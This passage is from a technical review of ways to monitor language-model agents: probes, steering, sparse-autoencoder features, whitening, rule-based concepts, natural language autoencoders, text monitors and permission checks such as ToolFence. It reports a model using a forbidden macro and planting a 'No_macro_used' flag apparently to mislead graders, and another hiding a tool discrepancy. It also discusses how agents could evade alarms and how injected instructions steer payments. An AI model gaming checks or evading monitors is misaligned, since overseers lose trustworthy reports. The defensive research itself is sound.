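Here μ_c and μ_e are the average activations for the two answers in the training data, and α is 0.5. The added vector is therefore half as long as the activation and points from the model's answer towards the probe's. When the answers agree, the method adds nothing. This step does not use the correct label, though training the probe required such labels.

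For this experiment, the lists had six pairs and the distraction was 256 tokens of code-like text. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Errors repaired by a random push | Errors repaired using the correct label | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
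| Pythia 6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

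Random pushes of the same length repaired far fewer errors, so the direction matters. The column for the correct label shows how well the repair would work if the probe were always right. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probe is the main limitation, since pushing toward the correct label would repair 94% of errors. For DeepSeek-Coder, even that repairs only 18%, so a better probe would hardly help at that layer. The last column shows the right answers that the repair turns into wrong ones when the probe is mistaken.

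These results show that intervening on this direction can be sufficient to change the model's answer, but they do not show that the model normally relies on it. On the failed prompts, the signal was evidently not enough to determine the answer. An operator who only wanted the right task could also use the probe's answer directly or put the decoded assignment back into the prompt. The second method raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points in a separate test on six models.

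The repair may not generalize far beyond this task. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two studies in which a probe could detect errors that were hard to correct. In their own replication with a fixed layer, the repair corrected at most 18.9% of errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. The probe also did little better than guessing on Pythia 1.4B's errors when a later instruction replaced an assignment, or when an assignment applied only within a stated part of the text. Policies contain many rules of both kinds, such as a permission that the developer later withdraws.

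### A direction for following instructions

Steering can work even when a direction doesn't represent what its name suggests. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that predicts whether a response will comply with its instruction. The one they found predicted compliance on new tasks but was close to chance on new types of instruction. Steering along it still improved compliance slightly compared with steering along random directions.

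The direction tracked how the prompt was phrased more than how difficult the task or the instruction was. That would explain why it could predict success and influence it a little without representing compliance in general. Some wordings lead a model to follow an instruction more reliably than others, and steering may have the same effect as a better wording. For an operator, rewriting the instruction may be a more practical use of such a result than steering.

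### Why removal is hard to interpret

If removing a direction leaves behaviour unchanged, the model may still need the information, because the activation may still contain it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which the activation contains the same label twice, h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the first copy leaves (0, y). The original probe then fails, but a newly fitted one can recover the label from the second copy.

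Jiang found the same in small models trained to track a running state, such as how many brackets are open. In one of them, a probe's accuracy was 0.987 before removal, and a new probe's was 0.988 afterwards. This makes either result of a removal test hard to interpret. A model that carries on as before may be using the other copy, and one that fails may have depended on the removed copy even though the information was still available.

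In a stricter test, researchers fit a probe, remove its direction and fit another, repeating until no linear probe does better than chance. They then remove all these directions while the model runs and compare the drop in task accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions reduced task accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random directions. Some of the same representations had looked unimportant when only one direction was removed. The stricter test can still miss information that only a nonlinear classifier could recover.

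A direction may also contain a confound, and removing the direction may then delete the confound but leave most of the useful signal. This could account for one result in a small, unreviewed test from April 2026, which covered refusal and flattery in four families of models. Removing the difference-of-means direction for refusal from a Gemma 2 model increased refusals by 3 percentage points. Removing a direction corrected for variation within each class reduced them by 17 points. The test removed only one direction at a time, so its failures don't establish that the model didn't use the information.

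In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) divided the direction of a truth probe into smaller parts. They studied the probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model had instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, then by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

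Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and their influence on the answer changed 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally large set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The first result is partly expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose those features for their influence on the answer. The weak effect of the probe-only features is more informative. They still had less effect when the features were ranked on half of the data and tested on the rest, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Most of the changes were from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct, so removing the features did not make the model honest.

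### Monitoring with a signal the model does not use

A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies violations, whether the signal causes them, results from them, or shares a cause with them. The Grounding Probe, for example, ranks answers well even though its observer's activations cannot have caused the unsupported claims.

In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the features that ranked high only for the probe shifted its score by about 24% but changed few answers. Removing the shared features changed more answers but shifted the score by only about 5%. A monitor using this probe could therefore raise an alarm when nothing relevant had changed, or miss a change in the model's answers.

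A necessity test, which checks whether a behaviour depends on the signal, is more valuable for an alarm that someone may try to evade than for a routine check on summaries, where good performance on new examples may be enough. If a developer trained a coding agent to avoid alarms, the agent could lose the signal and keep making unauthorised edits. An attacker who can influence the activations could aim for the same result. If the edits depended on the signal, suppressing it would tend to prevent them too, although the agent might still learn another way to make them.

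## Readouts in features, written rules and plain language

Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.93 that the summary of the company report contains an unsupported claim. The score doesn't show what raised it, so the operator still has to find the sentence about the factory in Poland. Some newer methods add a reason to the score, and others replace the score with text. Either kind of explanation is faithful if it describes what the activations contain or what the detector used. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, since anyone who compared the summary with the report could guess that the sentence about the factory raised the score.

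### Features that mark unsupported answers

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens from the features of a sparse autoencoder. For Llama 2 7B, the autoencoder has about 131,000 features, of which it uses 192 at each token. RAGLens selects among them in four steps:

1. Run the passages, the question and the answer through the model, and convert the activation at each answer token into feature values.
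2. For each feature, keep only its highest value anywhere in the answer.
3. Measure how much this value reveals about the annotators' label, and keep the 1,000 most informative features.
4. Fit a curve for each of these features that turns its value into a contribution to the prediction.

Taking the highest value suits errors that occupy only a few tokens, such as an invented date. On summaries it gave an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.751 when Xiong and colleagues used only the last token.

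The measure in step 3 is mutual information:

I(z; ℓ) = Σ p(z, ℓ) log₂ [p(z, ℓ) / (p(z) p(ℓ))]

Here ℓ is the label and z is the feature's highest value, sorted into one of 50 bins. Suppose half of all answers are ungrounded, and a feature appears in 40% of the ungrounded answers and 10% of the grounded ones. Knowing whether the feature appears in an answer gives about 0.09 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. A feature that appears equally often in both groups gives none.

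The final prediction is a sum, where each f is one of the fitted curves:

log-odds of "ungrounded" = β + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

An operator can therefore see which feature contributed most to an alarm and at which token it peaked. On answers by Llama 2 7B, RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841 on RAGTruth and 0.876 on Dolly, roughly 0.1 and 0.08 above ReDeEP's. It also did better than ReDeEP on the 13B model, though only slightly on Dolly. The features themselves add little accuracy, since Xiong and colleagues got similar results when they applied the same selection to raw activation entries and kept many of them. Transfer depended on the training data. A detector fitted on RAGTruth scored 0.802 on AggreFact, a collection of news summaries, but one fitted on AggreFact scored 0.533 on RAGTruth.

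The contributions are faithful to the detector because they are the terms it adds up. The features' names are less certain. GPT-5 wrote each name from 24 examples, and it described feature 22790 of Llama 3.1 8B as "unsupported numeric/time specifics". To check this name, Xiong and colleagues gave it to GPT-5 with 24 new examples and asked how strongly the feature would respond to each. Its ratings correlated with the real values at 0.67. However, the test covered only this feature, and the examples marked the three tokens where it was most active, so GPT-5 did not have to find them itself.

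Editing the source is a more direct check. In one summary, the model wrote that eligibility for a military medal began on January 1, 2021, although the article gave no year. A feature for ungrounded numbers was high on this date. It dropped when Xiong and colleagues added 2021 to the article and stayed high when they added 2023 instead. In another example, the feature also dropped when they removed the source passages, even though this left the numbers with no support. An operator who took the feature to mean "unsupported number" would wrongly conclude that those numbers were supported. These edits cover one example from each of RAGTruth's three tasks.

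Steering feature 22790 upward just before an invented age made the model write "an unspecified age", while steering it downward produced another invented number. The feature may therefore be more like an internal warning than a cause of the error, but the evidence comes from only a handful of sentences.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether showing a model where an error is helps the model correct it. They had Llama 2 7B revise its answers, and people judged 45 of them. Before revision, 32 contained unsupported content. That number fell to 28 after a warning alone and to 25 when the warning also marked the suspect words.

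### Distance from compliant responses

RAGLens was trained on thousands of annotated answers, which an operator is unlikely to have for its own rules. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) start from examples of compliance and measure how far a new response departs from them.

They tested this on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations with business agents, each with a written policy. One policy has three numbered rules, and rule 3 requires the agent to grant discounts of up to 15% on request. A customer asks a landscaper to cut a quote from $10,005 to $8,504, the agent refuses, and the label records a violation of rule 3. (The requested discount is in fact 25 cents over the limit.)

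For each rule, GPT-5.1 wrote pairs of responses, one compliant and one in violation. Rachmil and colleagues grouped the policies into 12 categories and took 100 examples for each. From the compliant examples in a training portion, they computed the average activation μ at the last token and the directions u₁, u₂, … along which the activations vary most. Whitening subtracts the average and rescales each direction by its standard deviation:

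y_k = u_k·(x − μ) / √λ_k

Here x is the activation of the new response and λ_k is the variance of compliant responses along direction u_k. The score is the length, or Euclidean norm, of the result over the top 15 directions:

s = √(y₁² + y₂² + … + y₁₅²)

For example, suppose compliant activations average (2, 1), and their two entries vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 4. A response at (2, 5) is one standard deviation from the average in the second entry, so it becomes (0, 1) after whitening and scores 1. A response at (5, 1) is closer to the average before whitening, but it becomes (3, 0) and scores 3 because it is three standard deviations away in the first entry.

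The method needs labelled violations, even though it doesn't train a classifier. Rachmil and colleagues used the remaining 20% of the examples, which included both violating and compliant responses, to choose the layer and the threshold. The threshold maximises the share of violations caught minus the false-positive rate.

F1 on DynaBench ranged from 66.8% with Mistral 7B to 86.0% with Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o mini scored 70.1% when given the policy, and DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to detect violations, scored 73.1%. The reference examples came from DynaBench's own rules, which helps if an operator can generate such examples for each new policy. The 86.0% may be too high, because Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.2% when Rachmil and colleagues compared whitening with other distance measures.

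They also scored 50 recorded runs of an airline agent, half of which contained violations. The AUROC was 0.87, but the F1 at the calibrated threshold was moderate and lower than GPT-4o mini's. The threshold came from generated conversations, and real runs with tool calls evidently produce a different range of distances.

A large distance means only that a response is unlike the compliant examples. A compliant response to an unusual request could be far from the average, and a violation could be close to it. In the landscaper's case, the score would not show which of the three rules the agent had broken. An operator could fit a separate reference for each rule, but Rachmil and colleagues tested references for whole categories.

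### Rules made of detected concepts

GAVEL can report which rule set off an alarm, because a person writes the rules and software evaluates them. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, defined 23 concepts, which they call cognitive elements. Some describe what the model is doing, such as creating content or threatening someone, and others are topics, such as taxation. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information, is

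create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

Here, "click" and "provide" mean that the model directs someone to click on something or hand something over. The researchers wrote roughly 300 short texts for each concept and asked the model to revise every text while thinking about the concept. They recorded the vectors that the attention mechanism added in several consecutive layers, and trained a small neural network to recognise the concepts from them. During a conversation, the network marks the concepts present at each token, and the software checks every rule against all the concepts that have appeared so far. The operator can change a rule without retraining the network if the network already recognises the concepts the new rule needs.

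GAVEL's AUROC with Mistral 7B was at least 0.98 on nine kinds of misuse, and GAVEL raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about related topics. A classifier trained directly on the kinds of misuse had a false-positive rate of 7%. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the task easier. GAVEL's false-positive rates on two collections of ordinary conversations were 8.8% and 0.8%.

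When a rule fires, the operator can see the rule, the concepts and the tokens. The logic is exact, but the concepts can be wrong, and the rule may be broader than intended. The rule against election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which would also cover a neutral leaflet on how to register to vote. The rule for tax scams is "threaten AND taxation". Because Rozenfeld and colleagues normally check the whole conversation, a user who asks about a tax return and later asks for a threatening line for a film villain could trigger it. An operator who read the marked tokens would quickly see the mistake.

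### A list of the instructions

An operator can't write a concept in advance for every instruction that might reach a model. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a system to list the instructions acting on Qwen3.5 9B, using only activations from its response. The system takes the vectors of the last 128 response tokens at one layer, converts them into the form of input tokens, and feeds them to a version of the same model that has a small set of extra trained weights and writes the list.

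In a first stage of training, PRISM learned to reproduce reference lists for about 280,000 prompts. Qwen3.5 9B had extracted these lists from the prompts, and in a sample of 180 items people judged 176 correct. Imitation penalises a correct item for being worded differently, so a second stage used a judge:

1. PRISM writes six lists from the same activations.
2. A language model compares each list with the reference and calculates a reward.
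3. Training makes lists with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is

coverage − 0.4 × invention − length penalty

Coverage is the share of reference instructions that the list includes, and invention is the share of listed items that have no support. If a prompt has four instructions and PRISM lists three of them plus an invented one, the reward is 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65. The penalty applies to lists less than half or more than one and a half times as long as the reference. Omissions lower the reward more than inventions do because an operator can see an invented item but not a missing one.

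Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on four settings with 250 examples each. The training data contained no hidden objectives or injected instructions.

| Setting | Instructions omitted | Items invented |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Constraints on role, style or format | 26.2% | 1.8% |
| Hidden objectives in the system message | 39.9% | 1.4% |
| Instructions injected into documents or tool output | 32.9% | 2.5% |
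| Average | 25.5% | 1.4% |

PRISM's lists omitted 17% of the instructions that encoded the hidden objectives and 35% of the injected instructions. PRISM could therefore alert an operator to an injection, but a list with no injected instructions would be weak evidence that none were present.

The rate of invention is low partly because the definition of a supported item is lenient. An item counts as supported if it fits the reference list, the prompt or the response, so PRISM could guess an instruction from the response and still get credit. The judge was also less reliable on inventions than on omissions. Its chance-corrected agreement with people on inventions was 0.44 at first, and 0.71 after Gressel and colleagues rewrote its prompt and retested it on the same 113 items.

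The list also doesn't separate the instructions a model received from those it followed. In one example, a user asked for an unofficial Instagram interface and the model refused, but PRISM still listed all seven parts of the request. The list is useful for finding out what someone asked, but this example doesn't support describing it as the instructions steering the model.

### Translating an activation into text

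PRISM can report only instructions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a system at Anthropic that can describe anything in an activation. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, receives only these paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. If its attempt is ĥ, training reduces the average squared error, L:

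L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Both models were first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 of the text that led up to each activation. This produced a readable style and a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rewarded the verbaliser only for good reconstruction, with a penalty to keep its writing from drifting too far.

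A high score doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose one entry of the activation represents the topic and has a variance of 99. Another represents permission for a tool call and is +1 or −1 equally often, so its variance is 1. If the verbaliser always describes the topic correctly but describes the permission at random, the reconstructor learns to output 0 for the permission entry. The error is 1 out of a total variance of 100, so the score is 0.99, although the text is wrong about permission half the time.

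The two models could also develop a private code in which an ordinary word stands for something unrelated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewording the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

False details are the more serious problem in practice. Given a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The rate of such false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Removing a true claim tended to hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual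 claims.

These checks compare a claim with the input, which isn't possible when the claim is about what the model believes or intends. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and those at the reported answer mentioned deception. A separate method that traces the influence of features confirmed that an earlier calculation had influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. It did not confirm an intention to deceive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the descriptions as a sign that the model had detected a discrepancy.

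A case from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to a broken rule. The model had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task. The macro and the variable can be verified in the code, but the motive appears only in the descriptions.

Editing a description can test whether it captures something that affects behaviour. In a toy task, a user asked for an odd number while the system message rewarded even ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The result supports that part of the description, although the model's behaviour in this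 task was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

The researchers also studied descriptions of the model's belief that it is being tested, which nobody can observe. These descriptions became more frequent when steering strengthened the belief and less frequent when steering weakened it. After the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the descriptions were equally or less frequent in all 11 sets of prompts. These results support using the descriptions to compare groups of runs, but not to judge a single run. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so an operator could apply it only to selected moments of a long run.

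### What an operator could read from each method

| Method | "Unsupported" | "Conflicts with rule 3" | "Not authorised" | How to check the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | Yes, with the suspect tokens | No | No | Edit the source to support the claim and see whether the feature drops |
| Whitening | No | Only that the response is unlike compliant ones | No | Score pairs of responses that differ only in whether they break rule 3 |
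| GAVEL | Only with a new concept for it | Yes, if concepts can express the rule | Only with a separate record of permissions | Read the tokens at which each concept appeared |
| PRISM | No | It may list rule 3, but not the conflict | It may list a prohibition, but not its violation | Compare the list with the prompt |
| Natural language autoencoder | Possibly, in free text | Possibly, in free text | Possibly, in free text | Look for repeated claims, then test them on matched cases or with another method |

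The entries for GAVEL and PRISM assume extra software. If PRISM lists "do not change existing files" and the agent is about to edit one, another program has to detect the conflict. The operator can usually read the rule in the prompt instead, which avoids the risk that PRISM omits it. PRISM's list might still reveal an instruction hidden in a long document. In the earlier example of the slow page, a GAVEL concept such as "change a file" could replace the overwrite forecast, and the permission would come from the service's record.

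A natural language autoencoder could in principle produce the words "not authorised" without such a record. The operator would then need to know whether the phrase came from the activation or from the verbaliser's guess about a typical situation. Fayyazi and colleagues' paired tasks could help test this, because a phrase that comes from the activation should appear much more often in the unauthorised version of a task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a model's belief that it is being tested, but not for permission.

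## Comparisons with reading the text and asking the model

An operator can also give the conversation to a language model, without the activations, and ask whether the agent broke a rule. This text monitor works on agents whose internals are secret, and it can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it down. A probe is worth having only if it adds something to the text monitor, and there is a mathematical limit on what it can add.

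### The information limit

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the limit as

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Y is what the monitor should detect or predict, such as whether the next call will be out of scope. O is everything the monitor can observe when it gives its score, and A is the model's activation at that moment. I(Y; A | O) is the information, in bits, that A adds about Y for a monitor that already has O.

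It is zero because a model with fixed weights computes its activations from the text it has read, so A = f(O). For each possible text o, the information is

Σ p(y, a | o) log₂ [p(y, a | o) / (p(y | o) p(a | o))]

A given text can produce only one activation, so p(a | o) is 1 and p(y, a | o) equals p(y | o). The fraction is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0. A reader with unlimited computation could run the model on the text and apply the probe to the resulting activation. Random sampling doesn't change this, because the sampled words are part of O.

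The limit assumes that the monitor sees everything the model read. Suppose the monitor's log leaves out the system message, which forbids edits in half of all runs. If the rest of the log looks the same either way, the text monitor can do no better than chance at telling whether an edit is allowed, and the activations could supply up to one bit of information. But the operator could add the system message to the log. Gao therefore asks researchers to state what the visible record omits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the similar point that a monitor that reads activations can beat one that reads the transcript only on questions that the activations settle but the transcript leaves open.

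The limit also assumes unlimited computation. A small text monitor may fail to work out something that a large model has already worked out from the same words, and a probe can read the result with very little extra computation. The probe can also give a score while the model is still writing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes often detected problems sooner and more efficiently than text classifiers. A probe may also need fewer labelled examples, since the model has already done most of the work of interpreting the text. Sarfati's overwrite probe worked even when the agent's reasoning block was empty. This is consistent with the limit, because the instructions and the code were still in the text.

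In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the computation that produced the behaviour. They gave models questions with two possible answers and added either a hint from the user or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The monitor had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint or instruction. The monitor was the same model with a small set of extra trained weights, which became active only after the answer and could use everything the model had computed.

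Oldfield and colleagues also trained monitors on altered copies of the conversation. One copy was reworded, one put the whole exchange into a single message, and one added a system message. Across four models, AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 with the original computation and 0.95 to 0.97 with the best altered copy. Using the original never improved AUROC by more than 0.014, although it helped more in cases where rewording changed the model's behaviour. Rebuilding the original activations by replaying the exact text gave nearly the same results as the live computation, as A = f(O) implies.

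The gap between the model's scores for its two possible answers alone had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. Like token entropy for tool calls, it is a baseline that an operator should try before training anything.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared how well probes and text monitors detect conversations in which a bad response could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using conversations that GPT-4o had generated, and tested them on six collections from other sources. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, but people who checked samples largely agreed with its labels.

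The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They needed about a millionth of the computation, if the service was already running the 70-billion-parameter model. For each token, the best type of probe computes two weighted sums of 8,192 numbers, which takes about 16,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 12 billion for a text monitor with 12 billion parameters.

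At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best text monitor detected 55%. The probe was also sensitive to single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed.

The probe takes little compute, which makes it useful as a filter. McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a text monitor, and averaged the two scores for these. When the text monitor was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, sending it 40% of conversations worked as well as running it on all of them. Combining the probe with a text monitor improved on most text monitors, but not on the strongest, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B.

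The probe improved with as few as 32 additional labelled examples from the setting where it would be used, and with more examples it outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The text monitors received no such examples, so this result shows that a probe is easy to adapt, but not that it would outperform a text monitor if both had the same data.

### Reusing a model's computation

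*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, measures the compute saved relative to separate classifiers of several sizes. The task was to detect prompts that seek instructions for biological weapons, including prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained every classifier on the same set of about 70,000 generated prompts.

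One difficulty is that a dangerous request may take up only a few words of a long prompt. Their best cheap probe scores each token and keeps a running average,

m_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × m_(t−1)

where s_t is the score of token t. The prompt's final score is the highest value of m. If two neighbouring tokens score 0.9 in a 1,000-token prompt where all the others score 0.1, the running average reaches 0.7, while the plain average is only about 0.10.

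The table compares the methods at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. It also gives the computation each method uses as a share of the main model's. The shares for the probes without an added question and for the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture secret.

| Classifier | Extra cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |
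| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about the prompt | 3% | About the same as the running average |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | About the same as a separate model costing 25% |

A probe can also decide which prompts a more expensive classifier sees. The cost for harmless prompts is then

total cost = C₁ + f × C₂

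where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1%, the second classifier costs as much as the main model, and 5% of prompts reach it, the total is 5.1%. With the best first stages, costs fell more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

None of this tests the probes against people who are trying to evade them. Some of the test prompts came from people who were attacking other Claude models and knew nothing about these classifiers. Using two stages could also give an attacker an easier target, because a prompt that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the strong one.

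### Asking a question before probing

An operator can also ask the model a question and then probe its activations instead of using its answer. Tillman and Mossing tried this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They added a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after each passage, then either compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" or fitted a linear probe to the activation at the last token.

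Both methods use the same computation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the trained probe. The model's answer was a strong baseline when there were few labelled examples. Probes could do better when there were many, most clearly at detecting wrong answers to obscure factual questions. Probes needed fewer examples when they read activations after the question than when the question was left out. Combining the probe's score with the model's answer was little better than using the better of the two alone.

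The probe's lead probably comes partly from labels, as in the comparison with the prompted grounding judge. Tillman and Mossing also put little effort into their prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. They add that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on other data, seemed to match or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

Adding a question takes more computation than running an ordinary probe, but several checks can share the processing of the conversation if their questions come after it. Suppose an operator runs ten checks on a 2,000-token conversation, each with a 40-token question. With the questions at the end, the model processes the conversation once and each question once, for a total of 2,400 tokens. If the questions have to come first, the model must process the conversation again for each check, for a total of 20,400 tokens.

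*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests a similar method on agents that sabotage their tasks. A probe that reads activations on a follow-up question had a higher AUROC than every text monitor and caught more sabotage at a 1% false-positive rate. To save money, the researchers ran the outside text monitors on only about a quarter of the steps, and the comparison is limited to those. On some of these steps, the text monitor refused to give a score or its provider blocked the request, which doesn't happen with a probe.

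### Reviewing code from another agent

Many coding agents run on closed models, which the companies using the agents can't probe. These companies can instead have an open model read the code an agent writes, and probe the open model. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* tests this approach with five open models.

The test set has 147 publicly disclosed flaws that developers fixed by changing a single function. A method succeeds if it gives the flawed version of the function a higher risk score than the repaired version, so guessing would succeed half the time. When the method is asking the model, the risk score is the model's probability of answering "Yes" to a question about vulnerability.

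| Method | Pairs ranked correctly, range across models | Models on which the probe was significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 61–67% | |
| Asking without examples | 34–50% | 3 of 5 |
| Asking with a few examples | 35–57% | 4 of 5 |
| Asking after written reasoning | 45–58% | 1 of 5 |

The advantage is modest, and compared with written reasoning it is mostly small enough to be due to chance. The models' written verdicts were of little use because they were the same for both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs.

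The lowest figure in the table is also less favourable to the probe than it looks. DeepSeek-Coder 33B ranked only 34% of pairs correctly when asked without examples. Unless many pairs were tied, reversing its scores would rank about 66% correctly, more than the 61% its probe achieved. Its output therefore contained a signal with the wrong sign, perhaps because repaired functions often contain more security checks and the model treated these as signs of a flaw.

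Length is a problem for the probe too. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares several methods on 1,000 similar pairs. Because most repairs add code, a rule that always labels the shorter function vulnerable was right 91% of the time, more often than any of the probes. Based on pairs of similar length, the study concludes that the probe uses more than length, but only for repairs that add code.

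### Permission checks outside the model

For scope, an operator can also have the service check each call before carrying it out. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, separates what the agent tries to do from what the service allows:

harmful execution = (call is outside the task's permissions) × (service executes it)

Each factor is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. A permission check can make the second factor 0 without changing the agent's choice. To measure this, Hagverdiyev had five small models read text containing malicious instructions, recorded the next call each model made, and submitted each call to services with different permissions. The models made 2,054 calls outside their tasks. With broad credentials, the service executed 1,649 of them. With credentials limited to the task's actions and files, it executed none of them and still accepted all 2,463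 calls within the task.

A correctly working check should produce this zero, since the researcher had listed the permitted actions and resources in advance. Such a list can't express every limit. In an earlier pilot, the list allowed an agent to make a legitimate payment twice.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, extend the rules to cover such cases. Their system works in three steps:

1. A language model that sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools writes the permissions for the task.
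2. An ordinary program compares every call with these permissions.
3. If no permission covers a call, a separate language model reviews it and may add one.

The program in step 2 allows a call only if

right stage of the task ∧ right tool and effect ∧ right arguments ∧ uses left > 0

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named on a bill, and an injected message gives a different account to pay. If the agent tries to pay that account, the program blocks the payment because the recipient doesn't match the bill, even though the tool and amount are the same. It would also block a second payment to the correct recipient, because the permission allows only one use.

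The table shows the effect on agents based on Llama 3.3 70B under a mixture of attacks:

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Language-model reviews per task | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 | 1.0× |
| Language model reviews every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without checks on arguments | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 | 1.7× |
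| ToolFence without new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 | 1.5× |

Most of the protection comes from the exact checks on arguments. But without a language model to add missing permissions, agents completed fewer tasks than with no defence, because nobody can foresee every step a request will need.

Most of the remaining failures concern meaning. In one task, the user's request listed the attacker's account as a new landlord's, and the program accepted the account number because it came from the expected source. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against Qwen3-max. The attacker spreads instructions over many records until a harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task, and the reviewing model may then grant overly broad permission.

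| Limit | What a rule can check | What someone still has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code but don't change it | The action and the file | Whether the developer wanted only a diagnosis |
| Pay the recipient on the bill | Whether the two account numbers match | Which bill the user meant and whether it is genuine |
| Pay only once | The number of payments so far | Whether a second payment is a repeat or a new debt |
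| Send a summary without confidential details | The recipient and the tool | Whether the text reveals anything confidential |
| Make only the changes the fix requires | Which files the agent may edit | Whether this edit is part of the fix |

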